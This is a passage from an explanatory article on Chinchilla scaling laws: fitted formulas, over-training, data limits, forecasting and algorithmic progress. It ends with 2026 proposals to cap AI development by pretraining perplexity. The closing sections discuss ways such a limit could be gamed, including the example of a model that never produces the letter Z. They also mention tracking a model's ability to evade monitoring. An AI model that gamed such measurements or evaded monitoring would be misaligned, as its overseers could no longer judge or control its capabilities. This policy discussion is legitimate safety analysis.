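When k is 1, this is the Chinchilla formula. When k is below 1, extra data makes extra parameters more valuable, and vice versa. The fitted values of k were 0.31 to 0.45 on Farseer and on a second set of 134 runs that Meta trained itself. The table gives the average percentage error on runs the team left out of the fit.

| Runs to predict | Farseer, additive | Farseer, with k | Meta's runs, additive | Meta's runs, with k |
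|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger models | 1.48% | 0.47% | 0.83% | 0.39% |
| More data | 1.98% | 0.88% | 1.44% | 0.58% |
| Well beyond both | 2.46% | 2.31% | 5.17% | 0.70% |

The gains are substantial in five of the six comparisons. The exception is the original Chinchilla measurements, where k is about 0.77 and the two formulas predict about equally well. Videau's team suggests that differences in how laboratories tuned their runs may partly explain why the interaction is stronger in some datasets. On this evidence, the additive formula is a good approximation in the middle of the range but a poor one for very lopsided combinations of size and data.

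The new exponent has no direct effect on the best split. The split that minimises the sum inside the brackets also minimises the whole expression, so a is still β/(α+β). The split changes only because the fitted values of α, β, A and B change. On Farseer, the additive fit gives a nearly constant best ratio of tokens to parameters, while the new formula and the direct estimates give one that falls as compute grows. At 2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, the additive fit gives about 380 tokens per parameter and the other two give 20 to 40.

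That gap is the paper's most striking claim, and it relies on extrapolating to nearly 5,000 times the largest budget in the main Farseer grid. The drift also reverses on Meta's own runs, where the fitted values imply that the ratio should rise with compute. Videau and colleagues therefore treat the drift's direction as specific to the dataset and training recipe.

The drift is also small compared with the gap between Kaplan's rule and Chinchilla's. The falling ratio on Farseer corresponds to an exponent *a* of about 0.56 to 0.58, and the rising ratio on Meta's runs corresponds to about 0.46. Both are much closer to Chinchilla's 0.50 than to Kaplan's 0.73. If compute grew a thousandfold, an exponent of 0.57 would make the best model about 51 times larger, compared with 32 times under equal growth and 155 times under Kaplan's rule.

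Other laboratories' results also vary with the data. Porian and colleagues report that the Chinese company DeepSeek found an exponent near DeepMind's on its main dataset but 0.578 on OpenWebText2, and attributed the difference to the higher quality of that text. Porian's team got 0.52 on OpenWebText2. They suspect that DeepSeek's larger runs used the dataset's roughly 30 billion tokens more than once, in which case the higher exponent reflects a shortage of fresh text.

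## How do model builders and AI forecasters use the result?

Model builders mostly treat the Chinchilla optimum as a reference point and deliberately train past it, which they call over-training. Hoffmann and colleagues left running costs out of their calculation, but a company that serves a model to many users pays for every token the model processes. When these costs are included, the best model is smaller and trained on more text.

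Sardana, Frankle and their co-authors made the argument formally in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2023). At 6N operations per token for training and 2N for running the model, the lifetime cost is about

6 × N × D + 2 × N × (tokens processed in use).

"Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal" calculates which model reaches a chosen loss at the lowest total cost of training and running it. For a builder expecting around a billion requests, that model is smaller than the Chinchilla optimum and trained for longer.

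The table uses Epoch AI's corrected version of the loss formula to show how much more training data smaller models would need to match the loss of a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute | Compute per token in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| 35 billion | 3.6 trillion | 104 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
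| 17.5 billion | 29 trillion | 1,680 | 5.2 | 0.25 |

Halving the model's size takes 30% more training compute and halves the compute needed to run it. The savings equal the extra training compute after users have put about 2.5 trillion tokens through the model, which takes a little over eight months at 10 billion tokens a day. Halving the size again takes much more training compute. Below about 11 billion parameters, no amount of text would be enough to match the larger model, because the loss from limited size alone would exceed the larger model's total loss above the irreducible minimum. The last row is only a rough guide, since the additive formula is least reliable for small models trained on very large amounts of text.

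### Over-training in practice

Microsoft AI, the division whose London hub Hoffmann went to lead, typically trains its main models on 500 to 1,000 tokens per active parameter to get a more compact model for heavy use. It places the "Chinchilla optimal region" at 100 to 200. MAI-Base-1, the model underlying MAI-Thinking-1, is a mixture-of-experts model with 962 billion parameters, of which 34.7 billion are active for each token. Its main training used 30 trillion tokens, or about 865 per active parameter, and later phases added another 3.55 trillion.

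The main training phase took roughly 6.2 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, about eleven times the compute used to train Gopher. At 100 tokens per active parameter, the same compute could have trained a model with 102 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens; at 200, it could have trained one with 72 billion on 14 trillion. Either model would probably have reached a lower loss, but running it would have taken two to three times as much computation per token.

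The range of 100 to 200 tokens is per active parameter. For a model with MAI-Base-1's proportions, that equals about 4 to 7 tokens per total parameter. The dense-model rule of 20 tokens per parameter falls between these ranges, so builders can't apply it to mixture-of-experts models by counting either active or total parameters. They have to measure the optimum again for each design.

Microsoft AI also uses small training runs to choose between designs. It trains a "ladder" of models of increasing size at a constant ratio of tokens to active parameters, fits a curve of loss against compute, and estimates how much compute the existing design would need to match a proposed one. One proposal was to put mixture-of-experts layers throughout the model instead of alternating them with dense layers. The existing design could match it with 94% of the compute and 73% of the training time, so Microsoft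 AI kept the alternating layers.

Most architecture tests on the ladder, though, run at 100 to 200 tokens per active parameter, while the main model is trained at several times that ratio. Builders who use the ladder therefore assume that a design that performs best at the lower ratio will also perform best at the higher one.

### Will there be enough text?

Increasing parameters and training tokens in equal proportion requires a great deal of text. The Chinchilla paper projects that a model with 1 trillion parameters would need 21.2 trillion tokens, and one with 10 trillion parameters would need 216.2 trillion. The larger model would take about 22,500 times Gopher's compute. Scaling up from GPT-3 to that compute budget with Kaplan's exponents would have required only about 5 trillion tokens, so the new rule gave forecasters a reason to estimate the supply of text.

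In *chinchilla's wild implications* (2022), the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued that data, rather than model size, had become the main constraint on language models. The argument used the Chinchilla paper's loss formula as printed. By that formula, even an infinitely large model trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens would have a slightly higher loss than Chinchilla, because its limited data would add 0.251 to the loss, while Chinchilla's limited size and data together add 0.247.

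The correction reverses that result. With Epoch's values, the infinitely large model's loss is 0.132 above the minimum, compared with 0.157 for Chinchilla. The correction weakens the case for a data shortage but doesn't remove it. Gopher's limited data still added about 2.6 times as much to its loss as its limited size did, while the two contributions were nearly equal for Chinchilla. Once builders had moved to the new allocation, they needed both larger models and more data.

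In *Will We Run Out of Data?* (2024), Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the stock of public human-written text is about 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for quality and for the value of repeating text. Their range was 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They projected that the largest training runs would use all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. In the main phase of training MAI-Base-1, Microsoft AI used about a tenth as many tokens as Epoch AI's central estimate and excluded text generated by language models.

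Over-training brings the limit closer. If a model trains on r tokens per parameter, then N = D/r and

C = 6D²/r.

At 20 tokens per parameter, a dense model would reach the data limit of 300 trillion tokens at 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOPs. At MAI-Base-1's ratio, counting active parameters, it would take about 6.2 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, roughly a fortieth as much compute. Forecasters who assume compute-optimal training will therefore predict the data limit too late if builders keep favouring small models. Training repeatedly on the same text or using machine-generated text could delay the limit, but the Chinchilla formula covers neither because DeepMind fitted it to runs with plenty of fresh text.

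### From predicted loss to timelines

Some forecasters have tried to go from the loss formula to the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did. The best-known attempt is Epoch AI's *The Direct Approach* (2023). It estimates how much training compute would be enough for a model to produce long pieces of work that a reader couldn't tell from human work. The reasoning runs as follows:

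1. Use the Chinchilla formula to predict the loss of a compute-optimal model for a given amount of compute.
2. Subtract E, the loss of an ideal predictor. The remainder measures how far the model's predictions differ from the real distribution of human text.
3. Work out how much text a judge would need to tell the two apart. For an ideal judge, each token of human text supplies evidence equal, on average, to this excess loss, so reaching odds of 100 to 1 takes about ln(100)/(L − E) tokens.
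4. Allow for the fact that human judges need more text than an ideal one.
5. Choose a length of work, such as a scientific paper, at which being indistinguishable from a human would be transformative. Solve for the compute, and use trends in spending, chips and algorithms to turn it into a date.

In Epoch's later fit, Chinchilla's excess loss is 0.157, so an ideal judge would need only about 29 tokens to identify human text at odds of 100 to 1. To pass as human for ten times as many tokens, a model needs a tenth of the excess loss. Along the compute-optimal path, the excess shrinks as C^(−αβ/(α+β)), which is C^−0.178 with the corrected values. A tenfold increase in length therefore requires about 400,000 times the compute, or nearly 3 million times with the original values. Uncertainty about the relevant length, or about how much slower human judges are, leads to much larger uncertainty about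 compute.

The method is meant to give an upper bound, since a model might do valuable work long before its text is indistinguishable from a person's. The main objection is that a moderate fall in loss doesn't show which abilities come with it. Near-perfect prediction of scientific text would require the abilities behind that text, but nobody is close to that limit. Average loss also counts every token equally, whether it completes a common phrase or the decisive step in a proof. Training after the text-prediction stage can add abilities without changing the loss that the formula predicts.

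Chinchilla shows how loosely loss and test scores are connected. By the corrected formula, its loss was only about 1.3% lower than Gopher's, yet its MMLU average was 7.6 points higher, although some of that gain came from better training technique. In a 2021 exercise, the average MMLU forecasts from 73 forecasters were 57.1% for June 2022 and 63.4% for June 2023. Gopher had already passed the first figure when Chinchilla beat the second, fifteen months early.

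A forecast based only on growing budgets would have missed Chinchilla's gain. The forecasters' error soon grew much larger. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-4 scored 86.4% by 2023 and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025, close to the ceiling of about 93% set by errors in the test's questions.

### How much compute did the new allocation save?

Forecasters also need to know how quickly algorithms improve, because a better method has the same effect as more compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. The move from Kaplan's allocation to Chinchilla's counts as part of this progress, since it lowered the loss without new hardware or a new architecture.

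The corrected loss formula gives a rough measure of its share. The table compares the compute used by three large models from 2020 to 2022 with what a compute-optimal model would have needed for the same predicted loss.

| Model | Compute used | Compute needed at the best split | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.2 × 10²³ | 1.9 × 10²³ | 1.6-fold |
| Gopher | 5.0 × 10²³ | 2.5 × 10²³ | 2.0-fold |
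| Megatron-Turing NLG | 8.6 × 10²³ | 2.9 × 10²³ | 2.9-fold |

At Ho's pace, halving the compute needed equals eight months of progress, and a 2.9-fold saving equals about a year. That is a large gain from changing two numbers, though the larger saving arose partly because Megatron-Turing NLG's builders went well beyond what Kaplan's rule recommended.

The new allocation also saves a larger fraction of compute at larger compute budgets. Scaling up from GPT-3 to 10²⁶ FLOPs by Kaplan's exponents would have produced a model of nearly 12 trillion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. A compute-optimal model could match its loss with about a seventh of the compute. Applying a single efficiency multiplier to the new allocation at every scale is therefore misleading.

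*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about algorithmic progress in general. It accounts for 6,930-fold of an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Most of that 6,930-fold gain came from replacing LSTMs, an older type of network, with transformers, and the benefit of the switch grew with compute. On a logarithmic scale, a two- to threefold saving from better allocation is about 7% to 11% of the 22,000-fold total. If the largest gains appear only at large scale, laboratories with small budgets have benefited much less from algorithmic progress than the 22,000-fold estimate suggests.

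### Limiting AI by its loss

In late 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using loss to help regulate AI development as well as predict it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that laboratories should compare their models by perplexity, which is e^L, where L is the loss. He also suggested "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they had better ways to understand and monitor AI behaviour. Eight days later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, called for laboratories to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes, with safeguards before each increase in capability, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

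A limit on loss has one clear advantage over a limit on compute, which is that it accounts for gains in the efficiency of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Chinchilla and Gopher would have been equal under a compute limit, but a loss limit would have reflected Chinchilla's better allocation of compute. Efficiency gains now matter a great deal. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOPs to train. That is less than the Chinchilla paper projected for a dense model of 1 trillion parameters, and some of these models advanced the frontier.

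Pachocki also published the losses of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed set of text from the company's own codebase. Cotra and Denain, of the AI evaluation organisation METR, analysed them in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. These losses aren't comparable with those in the Chinchilla paper, which come from different text and a different tokenizer.

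The value of E, the loss floor, is also unknown for OpenAI's test set, and Pachocki lists this among the problems with his proposal. The floor affects how to interpret any limit. For example, a fall in loss from 0.80 to 0.70 removes a third of the avoidable loss if the floor is 0.50, but two thirds if it is 0.65. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but he says he doesn't know what they will be.

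A more practical problem is that laboratories use different tokenizers, so their losses per token are not directly comparable. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's tokenizer splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's does. If two models have a total error of 300 on the same passage, and one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their losses per token are 3.0 and 2.3, although they predict the passage equally well. Dividing the total error by the passage's length in bytes solves this, and Hoffmann's team did so when they compared Chinchilla with other models on the Pile. The laboratories would still have to agree on test documents that none of them had trained on.

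Jared Kaplan, who was first author on the 2020 scaling rule paper and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

His first objection was that pretraining loss misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn from feedback on tasks such as solving problems and writing code. In the figures 凤凰网 reports from his article, GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a loss limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

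OpenAI's data support this objection. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, observes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress between them came from later stages of training. A forecast based on the Chinchilla formula alone would also have missed that progress.

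Kaplan's second objection was that a developer could make a model's measured loss worse without weakening the model. The third was that a limit on pretraining would push laboratories towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against human intentions. He proposed also tracking a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

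*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), by AI forecasters Larsen, Lifland and Westover of the AI Futures Project, gives an extreme example of gaming such a limit. A model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. The forecasters expect auditors to catch anything so obvious, but they worry about subtler cases, such as a change of training objective.

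Larsen and colleagues also worry that, while a limit is in force, laboratories could keep discovering better training methods without using them in large runs, and then advance very quickly if the limit were lifted or broken. Another worry is that existing pretrained models may already be good enough for further reinforcement learning to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They still favour a perplexity limit, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance, and would favour it more if it also restricted research into better pretraining methods.
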